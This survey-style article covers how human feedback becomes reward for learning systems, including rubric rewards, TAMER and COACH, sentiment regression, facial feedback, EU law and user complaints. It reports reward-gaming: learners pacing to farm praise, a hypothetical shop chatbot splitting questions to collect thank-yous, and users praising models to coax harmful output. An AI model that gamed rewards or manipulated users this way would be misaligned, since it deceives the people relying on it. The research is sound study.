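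The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% checked truth or penalised unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could become bloated or misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this part of their evidence is correlational, and their judges without a rubric were also language models, which may share blind spots. But the disagreement is hard to explain as a marking error, since the same judges produced both verdicts.

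Human experts have also disagreed with a rubric score. *SoK* reports a study of a Polish professional exam in which a model marked three model-written legal judgments by the official criteria and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points.

Researchers have tried several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model doesn't always train on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's faults in place, and tries to fix them before training starts. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality get worse while the total score rises. Part of their remedy is to recover missing criteria from an overall preference signal, which gives no reasons for the preference.

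### Rewards a program can check

A developer can remove the rater from the scoring if a program can check whether the output is right. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the usual methods for mathematics and programming are looking for an exact match with a known answer and running unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. Gunjal and colleagues treat such a check as a rubric with a single criterion, where the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

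Mood, charm and a confident tone can't affect such a check. The developer still makes an evaluation, but does so in advance by choosing the test. For the shoe shop, the program might check that the pair in the basket is size 9.

A program can check more than this if someone thinks to ask for it. It could count how often the customer had to repeat the size, or compare the price of the shoes with that of the pair the customer first wanted, but it couldn't determine whether the chatbot had been condescending. Lambert's example of a checkable request is to write a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. A program can check the letters, but readers have to judge whether the poem is any good.

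Checking only the result also gives little information about how the system reached it. Chen and colleagues describe models that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning during mathematical training, and rubrics that penalise the faulty steps. They also report a study in which combining rewards from checkable problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. For the shop, a failed stock check wouldn't show whether the cause was an outdated list or the training.

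### Four kinds of caregiver feedback

A developer loses little by taking emotion out of feedback if a system learns nothing useful from emotional reactions. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, September 2026) is a rare direct comparison of emotional reactions with other kinds of feedback. The researchers trained small language models on the ways adults respond to children.

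They started with models that had read only adults' side of conversations with children, from a collection of transcripts called CHILDES. Some models read 100,000 words, some 1 million and some 10 million. The researchers then labelled the adults' replies to real children automatically, for four kinds of feedback:

- Structural alignment is reuse of the child's sentence pattern. A child says "I eat" and the adult answers "Mommy eats too".
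- Communicative feedback consists of acknowledgments, such as "okay", and clarification requests, such as "huh?"
- Semantic contingency means staying close to the child's meaning.
- Affective feedback is warmth, support or approval, such as "that's amazing!"

For each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model to predict from a child's utterance how strongly the adult's reply would show it. Acknowledgments and clarification requests also had a reward model each, and a predicted clarification request, such as "huh?", lowered an utterance's score. The small language models then produced their own utterances and learned to raise the predicted score. During this stage, the language models were not shown any replies. A model in the affective condition was given only a number estimating how warmly an adult would have responded, rather than a reply such as "that's amazing!"

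The researchers used an automatic classifier to check whether the resulting utterances were grammatical. The table gives the estimated change in the probability of a grammatical utterance, compared with the same models before any feedback, so +.077 is a rise of 7.7 percentage points.

| Feedback used as reward | 1M words | 10M words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +.077 | +.060 |
| Clarification requests | +.050 | +.031 |
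| Acknowledgments | +.017 (not significant) | +.017 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −.038 | −.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −.092 | −.061 |

The results at 100,000 words were too erratic to include in these estimates. Communicative feedback as a whole gave +.033 and +.024, though the second figure was not significant by the usual standard.

Affective feedback also made utterances longer, which gives more chances for mistakes. But length alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the estimates already adjust for it. A simpler explanation is that when adults respond warmly, they usually aren't responding to grammar. One of the affective models produced "Want mama do it?", which might well delight a parent. The researchers suggest that warmth could encourage children to vocalise more, which may help them in other ways.

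Staying close to the child's meaning harmed grammar even more than warmth did, although it needn't involve emotion. Liu and colleagues think this is because adults often repeat a child's faulty sentence in correct form, which keeps the meaning. A reward for close replies would then favour the faulty sentences that prompted them. So it seems to matter more whether adults' reactions depend on what the designer wants to teach than whether they are emotional.

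The study also doesn't show that plain corrections work better than warmth, because it didn't include any plain corrections. "Huh?" doesn't give the child the right form, and an adult who says "Mommy eats too" isn't correcting anything. The affective condition also mixes warmth with approval, which is partly a judgement. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they couldn't hear tone of voice or see facial expressions, which probably convey much of a parent's warmth.

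The gains from structural alignment and clarification requests may also be shallow. None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP and Zorro, two standard tests of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. An artificial reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did improve the scores, so the training method could raise them. The models may have learned to stick to safe sentences such as "he is a turtle" without learning any more grammar. They were also tiny, with two layers compared with twelve in the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers built them to study how children learn, and don't claim that the results apply to large chatbots.

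### Praise and task information in human learning

Research on human learners also finds that praise teaches less than information about the task. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 measured effects of feedback on performance. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Their explanation is that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self.

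Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, reached a similar view of praise in schools. They put its average effect at 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for corrective feedback. Praise aimed at the pupil, such as "good girl", rarely contains information that helps the pupil do the task better. They don't object to praise that comes with information about the work.

This resembles the caregiver result but has different causes. A pupil who hears "good girl" may start thinking about how clever she seems, or avoid a harder problem that could spoil the impression. Kluger and DeNisi's explanation depends on this kind of self-concern, but the small models in the caregiver experiment needn't have any. Rewarding warmth made them less grammatical because training reinforced what the reward model scored highly rather than grammar.

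Bare approval can also be much more useful to a machine than to a pupil. A pupil who gets one "good" for an essay learns very little. A developer using RLHF can collect verdicts on thousands of answers, and the system can learn what the approved ones have in common. But a pupil who is told "Good, you checked the stock before answering" also learns the reason for the praise. If the developer turns that sentence into a reward of +1, the system gets only the approval.

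## Finding what praise or criticism refers to

Suppose the shop's chatbot checks the stock, offers size 9 in blue, mentions free returns and makes a joke, and the customer types "good". The customer may have liked the size, the colour or the joke, may be relieved that the third attempt worked, or may be reacting to something from several messages ago. "Good" may also mean only "better than last time". A developer who records +1 still has to decide which part of the reply should become more likely.

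Researchers faced this credit assignment problem well before today's chatbots, when they let people train robots and game-playing programs by pressing buttons for good and bad. They tried several ways of interpreting the presses, each based on a different assumption about what people mean by praise.

### Reward, TAMER and COACH

The simplest approach is to treat praise as ordinary reward and train the program to collect as much of it as possible over time. The value of an action is then

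Q = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where f₀ is the feedback on the action itself, f₁ is the feedback on the next one, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later feedback counts. If praise comes only at the end of a long task, the program has to work out which of many earlier steps earned it, and that can take a great many attempts.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that a watchful trainer makes most of this work unnecessary. A trainer can see where an action is leading and react soon after it, so the reaction is already a judgment of the action's long-term effects. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), works like this:

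1. The program predicts what feedback the trainer would give to each available action.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer reacts, the program compares the reaction with its prediction and corrects the prediction.
4. If the trainer does nothing, the program changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or left.

This amounts to setting γ to 0, so the program never chooses an action that it predicts will draw criticism now in order to get praise later. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reported that in the first test, on the game Tetris, the program cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game and learned about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves. The trainer's signal can be anything that can be converted to a number, and later versions take it from the trainer's facial expressions.

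TAMER still has to match each reaction to an action. A robot may choose a new action every 33 milliseconds, while people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event. TAMER therefore spreads each reaction over the actions in that window. The right delay depends on the trainer and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that a delay of just over a second worked in its setting, compared with 0.2 seconds in earlier work. Matching is easier in chat because a message usually follows the reply it is about, although "thanks for all your help" refers to much more than the last reply.

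TAMER also works best if the trainer gives the same action the same feedback every time. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers instead raise their standards as the program improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain tiles. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, and in the third it was alright for every worker, with the dog taking a detour that avoided the forbidden tiles.

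The workers rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (treats). For the first step of the third round, the average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. So, on average, workers praised the same step only if they had seen the dog do worse before.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

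advantage = value of this action − average value of what the program currently does in this situation.

Many reinforcement learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates whether those actions turned out better or worse than expected. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes COACH as replacing the critic with a human. The human's feedback makes an action more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

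Suppose a customer has already given their size. Ignoring it is worth 0, asking for it again is worth 4, and using it is worth 10. These invented values give the following advantages:

| What the chatbot usually does | Ignoring the size | Asking again | Using the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the size | 0 | +4 | +10 |
| Asks again | −4 | 0 | +6 |
| Uses the size | −10 | −6 | 0 |

A customer who is used to a chatbot that ignores the size may be pleased when it asks for it again. Once the chatbot reliably uses the size, the same question is annoying, and the customer no longer praises it for getting the size right. If a program treats praise as ordinary reward, this silence counts as a loss, even though the customer has just come to expect good service. In COACH, silence leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

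The dog experiment fits the formula only roughly. A dog that was alright before and is alright again should have an advantage of about zero, but the workers criticised it at least as much as a dog that had gone from good to worse. Perhaps they expected some progress by the third round.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but under TAMER a single reward for this made it start driving forward. TAMER had predicted a much larger reward, so the single one lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour.

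A similar problem could arise with customers. Someone who wrote "brilliant, thank you so much!!!" on Monday may write "ok thanks" on Friday after an equally good answer. TAMER would count the second message as evidence that the answer was worse than predicted, while COACH would count it as mild encouragement. COACH can also be wrong, since "ok thanks" can be a polite way of giving up.

The trainer in the robot tests could also choose how far back in time praise applied. With the ordinary buttons, the credit given to earlier actions halved about every half second. With a stronger reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve. The trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave the stronger reward to credit the whole journey. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned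 three. But the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, so this is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

### When a learner maximises praise

Suppose someone is teaching a dog to walk up a path to the house. They say "good dog" (+0.5) for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back, and they give a biscuit (+1) at the door, which ends the lesson. If the dog is one step from the door and treats each reaction as a judgment of that step, it goes in. If it adds up future rewards with γ = 0.9, going in is worth 1, but stepping back and forth forever is worth

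(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.9³ × 0.5) + (0.9⁵ × 0.5) + … ≈ 2.37.

So the dog paces up and down and never enters the house. With these rewards, pacing is the better strategy whenever γ is above about 0.78.

Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used these cycles to find out what people intend when they praise. Teachers who mean praise as a reward should avoid creating these cycles, or at least remove them once the dog starts pacing, while teachers who mean it as the message "that step was right" have no reason to worry about them.

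In the first experiment, 39 people reacted to single steps by different virtual dogs in a garden of nine tiles. Their responses could range from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers also asked them which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing, and used each person's answers to identify loops that a dog would find attractive. Thirty-six people created at least one such loop. A six-step loop up the path and back through the forbidden flowerbeds earned an average of +1.20.

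The type of reward or punishment made little difference. In a follow-up, half of the participants chose among shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half chose among degrees of scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 out of 40 people in the first group and 35 out of 40 in the second. People seem to have used even biscuits mainly to say "correct". Similarly, *Punishment* found that people expect punishments that convey a message without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as those that impose one.

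Ho and colleagues then checked whether praise fades. In one version, the dog improved over several days and then performed perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps declined steadily but was still about +0.43 at the end. This matters for COACH because, as *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains, the advantage averages zero over the program's own current choices. If people's praise matched the advantage exactly, a program could gain nothing by repeating what it already does. Real praise fits this pattern only partly, since it declines but stays positive.

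In the last set of three experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, who taught one of six learning programs. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two used each reaction as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct. People taught both types to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the second type to finish the task. The reward-maximisers often kept walking around to collect more praise. All six programs could learn the task from simulated teachers that rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes.

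The teachers did not reduce their praise when a learner exploited it. In two of the three experiments, some reward-maximisers appeared to get slightly more praise. Programs that could plan ahead were generally harder to teach than those that learned by habit, because they were better at finding the loops. The results were similar when the learner was a cartoon child instead of a dog.

One remedy is to make the learner short-sighted. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), people trained dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles. People did fairly well when the dog cared little about future rewards and changed its behaviour quickly. An ideal teacher who knew exactly how each dog learned could have trained all of them equally fast, in about 11 steps on average, so the differences probably came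 from what people assumed about the dogs. Showing people how each reaction would change the dog's behaviour helped only a little. However, Ho and colleagues note that short-sightedness stops a learner from generalising usefully to future actions.

These experiments used simple virtual learners, and Ho and colleagues did not test how people teach something they know to be an AI system. They also note that when the learner makes only one choice, feedback leads to the same behaviour whether the learner treats it as a reward or a message. So a developer who trains a chatbot on separate ratings of single answers is less exposed to this problem. The problem could return if the developer rewards the total number of thank-yous in a conversation. The shop's chatbot might then ask for the size, colour and width in separate messages to collect three thank-yous, although the customer would have preferred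 one form.

### Splitting a message into sentiment and target

Feedback given by pressing a button has a strength and a time, but feedback given in a sentence can also name what it is about. Sumers and colleagues based their method of interpreting feedback on this difference. In their online game, the learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Only the teacher, who gave feedback after each round, could see the values.

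The researchers recruited 104 pairs, who played ten rounds each. They sorted the teachers' messages into three forms, which differ in what the sentiment applies to:

| Form | Example | Sentiment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | −10 | Everything the learner just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | Everything in the top left corner |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | +13 | Light-blue squares only |

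Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. The total is more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. Teachers usually began with descriptions and moved to praise as the learner improved, so "good job" late in the game probably meant "keep doing that", whereas a program using COACH would treat it as "better than usual".

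Before any learning, the method splits the messages at punctuation marks. A standard program called VADER then rates the sentiment of each piece from −1 to +1, and the researchers multiply this rating by 30. Next, a classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled messages identifies the form. Finally, the method searches for the names of colours, shapes and corners to determine the target. This produces a sentiment ζ and a list of numbers f, which records how much the message is about each feature.

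In symbols, the model that links them to the teacher's preferences w is

ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + random error.

This is a Bayesian linear regression. The learner starts with a rough guess about each preference and a measure of how uncertain that guess is, and adjusts both after every message.

Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners. The *literal* learner used the method as described. The *pragmatic* learner added two rules about what people leave unsaid. If a message named something without sentiment, such as "pink circles", the learner assigned it a sentiment of +15. It also lowered its estimates for everything the message didn't mention, on the assumption that teachers talk about what matters. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the teacher's preferences directly from the message and the objects collected.

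The researchers then paired 148 new teachers with one of these learners each. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Human | 44.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Literal | 34.7 |

The pragmatic learner clearly beat the literal one and came close to the human learners, who had some extra help because they could see their scores. It beat the literal learner because it better inferred what the teachers meant by mentioning some things and leaving out others. The pragmatic and literal learners used the same sentiment scores, so the difference didn't come from a finer reading of the teachers' emotions.

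Sumers and colleagues also tested the learners on one form of feedback at a time, drawn from many teachers. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with evaluations and 31.7 with imperatives. It probably scored low with imperatives because a corner contains several kinds of object, so the learner credits all of them when told "top left".

### A worked example

An invented example with two features, pink and yellow, shows how the regression divides credit. The learner's estimate of each preference starts at 0 with a variance of 1, and the random error also has a variance of 1. The learner collects two pink objects and one yellow one, and the teacher writes "Good job", which has a sentiment of +3.

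The learner had predicted a sentiment of 0, so the surprise is 3. To share it out, the learner adds up the possible sources of variation, which are pink (2² × 1 = 4), yellow (1² × 1 = 1) and random error (1), for a total of 6. Pink's estimate rises by 2/6 of the surprise, to 1.0, and yellow's rises by 1/6, to 0.5. The rest of the surprise counts as random error.

The praise was for both colours together, so evidence that yellow deserved less of it is now also evidence that pink deserved more. The covariance between the two estimates is therefore negative, at −1/3. The variance of yellow's estimate has fallen to 5/6.

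Next the teacher writes "Yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −2. The learner had predicted +0.5, so the surprise is −2.5. The variance is 5/6 for yellow plus 1 for random error, or 11/6. The learner's estimate for yellow therefore changes by (5/6)/(11/6) = 5/11 of the surprise, and its estimate for pink by (−1/3)/(11/6) = −2/11 of it.

| | Pink | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0 | 0 |
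| After "Good job" (+3) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After "Yellow is bad" (−2) | 1.45 | −0.64 |

The learner's estimate for pink rises although the second message didn't mention pink. A teacher whose true preferences were 2.5 for pink and −2 for yellow would have sent exactly these two messages, since (2 × 2.5) − 2 = 3. The estimates now have the right signs but are still too close to zero, because the learner has seen only two messages and allows for error in both.

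If the teacher had stopped after "Good job", the learner would have kept collecting yellow objects that the teacher dislikes. The praise was sincere, but it didn't identify what the teacher liked, so the learner gave some of the credit to the wrong feature.

Suppose the second message had been only "Yellow". It has a target but no sentiment, so the learner should leave the estimates at 1.0 and 0.5. If a program recorded the missing sentiment as 0 by mistake, the estimates would move to about 1.09 and 0.27, as if the teacher had said that yellow makes no difference. If it assumed a positive sentiment, such as +2, they would move to about 0.73 and 1.18. That would be right if the teacher meant "get the yellow ones" but badly wrong if the message was a complaint.

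### What sentiment adds to a correction

When the wording of a correction is unclear, sentiment shows whether the customer likes or dislikes the feature it mentions. "Size 9" is clear on its own because customers normally name the size they want. "The heel" is less clear, since a customer might write it about a feature they love or about their reason for returning the shoes. "The heel is awful" makes the complaint clear, as does "the heel is too high", which is calmer and also identifies what to change.

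Describing how good or bad something is can also help the learner in later cases. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues compared instructions, such as which mushroom to pick, with descriptions, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. In their simulations, instructions worked better when the learner had to make only one choice under supervision, while descriptions worked better when it had to make many choices alone. Similarly, "Show me the flat pair" is enough for today's order, but "High heels hurt my feet" would also help the chatbot next month, when the shop has different shoes.

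Emotion could show how strong a preference is, as well as whether it is positive or negative. If the teacher in the worked example had been furious about yellow, the sentiment might have been −4 instead of −2, and the final estimates would have been about 1.82 and −1.55. Those estimates are better if the teacher really does dislike yellow that much. But the model treats a point of sentiment as the same amount of preference in everybody, so it would produce the same estimates for someone who scored −4 only because they write everything in capitals.

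Sumers and colleagues chose the multiplier of 30 by trying a range of values in the original game, where they knew what every object was worth. "The light-blue squares are high valued" still came out at +13, although no object was worth more than 10. With their settings, one message about a single kind of object moves the learner's initial estimate about 98% of the way to the stated sentiment. A shop doesn't know its customers' true preferences, so it can't check its scale against them.

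The model also depends on people being honest, or at least on their errors averaging out to zero. A polite customer who writes "Good job" about an answer they disliked would produce the same estimates of 1.0 and 0.5 as a customer who meant it. Since habitual politeness is a bias, more messages won't correct it. A customer who exaggerates complaints to get refunds biases the estimates in the opposite direction.

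A designer who suspects that a feeling has an unrelated cause can give the message less weight. If the designer raises the error variance for "Good job" from 1 to 4, the estimates rise only to about 0.67 and 0.33. This works for occasional bad moods if the designer can tell which messages they affect, but it does not work for habitual politeness.

Finally, the regression can attribute praise or criticism only to the features it includes. Sumers and colleagues mention that some learners in the human games didn't listen and that their teachers became frustrated. If a teacher says "this is useless" because the learner is ignoring them, a model that includes only colours and shapes will attribute the criticism to whatever the learner has just collected. For the shoe customer on their third attempt, the shop would need to include "ignored an earlier correction" as a feature. Otherwise, the model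 might treat the customer's exasperation as evidence that they dislike blue shoes.

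## Reading faces, voices and messages for feedback

People soon tire of pressing buttons to give feedback. In a large test of TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's feedback, people pressed often early in training and much less later. To keep getting feedback, a developer could look for it in things people do anyway, such as smiling, frowning, sighing or typing "thanks", but would have to work out what each signal meant before using it.

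### Faces and voices

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, ran that test on 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, and kept the data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes teaching a program to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one key for good play and another for bad, while a camera filmed their face. The researchers told about half of the visitors that the program would also learn from their expressions, although it learned only from the key presses. More than half of the visitors saw a leaderboard that compared their program with those of relatives or friends in the same room.

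The researchers then trained a neural network to predict whether a person had pressed good or bad, using two seconds of video centred on each key press. They tested it on people who were not in the training videos. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| What visitors experienced | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| Neither the instruction nor the leaderboard | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would count | 70% |
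| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

People who thought their expressions counted moved their mouths more, so they were probably posing to some extent. The leaderboard raised accuracy without any instruction to pose, perhaps because people cared more about the result.

All of these clips came from moments when someone had just decided to praise or criticise, so the network never had to detect whether a person was reacting to the program. Li and colleagues point out that someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the program. They didn't test the network in live training, but replaced the recorded key presses with the network's predictions and trained the program again. In the first three groups, the result was only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, the program scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 with the actual key presses.

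Combining several readings of the same person probably helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because someone who grins when the game goes wrong is likely to do so every time. With independent errors, the majority of five readings, each 66% accurate, would be right 78% of the time.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether people's faces are informative when they aren't trying to teach. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers deliberately made the taxi drive badly, paid the observers in proportion to its earnings and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

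Six of the researchers then watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst using the observers' reactions. On average, they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the six got about 78% right and the worst about 41%, and only the best did clearly better than chance. So the faces contained some information about the taxi's performance, but most of the six found it hard to extract.

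Cui and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the taxi's points from facial and head movements without first naming an emotion. They report that it could rank the events from recorded reactions, help a taxi improve from live ones, and rank a robot's attempts at sorting rubbish.

Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, did name the emotion first. Sixteen volunteers taught a simulated drone which of three objects to look for on each of three commands. After each flight, they showed their approval or disapproval to a webcam for five seconds and also labelled the reaction as positive or negative. A standard program estimated how likely it was that the face showed each of seven expressions, and the researchers turned these probabilities into a reward:

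reward = 3 × happy + 1 × surprised + 0 × neutral − 2 × disgusted − 2 × afraid − 3 × angry − 3 × sad.

A face that the program rates as 60% happy, 30% neutral and 10% sad therefore gives a reward of 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

The drone learned all three commands in 57% of the 21 sessions and two of them in another 19%. The volunteers were trying to make their faces readable, yet many reactions they had labelled negative produced a positive reward. Some volunteers' approving and disapproving faces were easy to tell apart, while one volunteer's were almost the same.

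The drone's learning rule can handle some of these differences because it compares each person's reactions only with one another. It starts every action at a value of 0 and always picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Suppose a dour person's face gives −0.5 for the right object and −2 for a wrong one. The drone will try each object once and settle on the right one, because −0.5 is the best average. But suppose a polite person smiles faintly at a wrong first choice, for a reward of +0.3. That object now has a higher value than the two untried ones, so the drone will keep choosing it as long as its average stays above 0. Pollak and colleagues also tried starting every action at +5, which forces the drone to try them all, but they preferred starting at 0, which was faster.

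Many psychologists doubt that an expression reliably indicates a particular emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than they would by chance, but that expressions vary substantially between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that many recognition programs learn from acted or exaggerated faces.

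Cui and colleagues avoided one part of this problem by skipping the emotion label. Their network only had to learn whether smiles tended to accompany good driving, not whether a smile meant happiness. But what it learned from 17 observers with money at stake may not hold for a bored customer, and they expect that training on the particular user would work better.

Voices probably present the same difficulties, since people also speak louder when a phone line is bad. Cui and colleagues count tone of voice as implicit feedback, but they tested only faces and head movements.

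### Using faces to divide up a rating

In a long conversation, a user's facial expressions can help with credit assignment even if they are a poor guide to the user's overall verdict. A customer may talk to a chatbot for half an hour and then give it a single score, leaving the developer to guess which replies led to that score.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem in *Global Reward to Local Rewards*, using 1,656 recorded video calls between people. The calls lasted 31 minutes on average, and afterwards the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers trained a reward model to score each remark from its text. The scores for a whole conversation should add up to the final rating, and each score should be close to 1 if the listener's expression was positive and close to 0 otherwise.

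Take an invented conversation with two remarks, a final rating of 3 and a smile only after the second remark. The rating alone is compatible with any two scores that add up to 3. If both aims count equally, the model chooses the scores r₁ and r₂ that make this sum as small as possible:

(3 − r₁ − r₂)² + (0 − r₁)² + (1 − r₂)².

The answer is r₁ = 0.67 and r₂ = 1.67. The rating mostly sets the total, and the smile sets the difference between the two remarks. Once trained, the reward model needs only text, so the developer doesn't have to film the chatbot's users.

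Lee and colleagues used such rewards to train Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Crowd workers then read replies to 100 conversations and said which ones met various criteria:

| Source of the reply | Positive | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | 27% | 28% | 80% |
| Trained on the final rating only | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Trained on faces only | 25% | 26% | 90% |
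| Trained on both | 44% | 42% | 81% |
| The person in the original call | 16% | 17% | 85% |

Neither signal alone made the replies more positive or the chatbot more attractive to use again, but the combination did. The results call for caution, since workers rated real people's replies (last row) well below the untrained model's on the first two criteria, perhaps because "Uh huh. Yeah." works in a call but looks poor on a page. Lee and colleagues also trained each version only once. They targeted how good a conversation felt, which is weak evidence of whether the chatbot was right. They warn that systems able to detect subtle facial cues could use them to manipulate people.

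### The law on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban matters most for paid raters, since they are at work when they judge outputs. A company in the EU that filmed its raters to find out which answers annoyed them would probably be breaking the law.

The wording of the ban doesn't limit the kind of data the emotion is inferred from. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about faces, voices and ways of moving. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 limit the ban to biometric data too. On this reading, a program may look for annoyance in what a rater writes, but not in how the rater types. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

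The workplace ban doesn't cover the shop's customers. A shop that read their faces would have to tell them, and the Act treats such systems as high-risk.

The Act's preamble gives scientific doubt as one reason for the ban, citing the limited reliability of these systems and the way expressions vary across cultures, situations and even within one person. Written messages vary in similar ways, since people use "great, thanks" both sincerely and sarcastically. The ban therefore doesn't separate reliable signals from unreliable ones, and a developer who uses only text still has to find out how far to trust it.

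### Are users' messages too noisy to learn from?

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 chat conversations. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. They still describe this feedback as a noisy signal to learn from, and their training experiments with users' complaints had mixed results.

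Feedback in users' messages is hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in a conversation, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback. Users also praise things a developer doesn't want. In a collection from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to do something harmful, and the users praised the model to encourage it. In WildChat, where people mostly brought real tasks, the requests that led to praise were better written than average. A developer who rewarded praise would therefore be rewarding quite different behaviour in each collection.

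For their training experiments, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write new answers both with and without seeing the user's complaint. A reward model preferred the answers written with the complaint only 19% of the time when it couldn't see the complaint, but 48% of the time when it could.

How valuable a complaint seems depends heavily on what the judge knows. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a judge who has read only the first request has no reason to prefer a vegan recipe.

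Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback itself is useful and that the problem lies in the judging. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, with and without the complaint. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

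Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared pairs of revisions, this time without seeing the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the rest, it chose the unfixed answer or called a tie. The revisions written without the complaint contained more style changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

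Another experiment suggests why the judge missed the repairs. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions written by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed a known error. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it would have needed the feedback. User feedback is most useful for errors the model can't fix alone, and a judge that can't fix them either is less reliable at telling whether the feedback helped.

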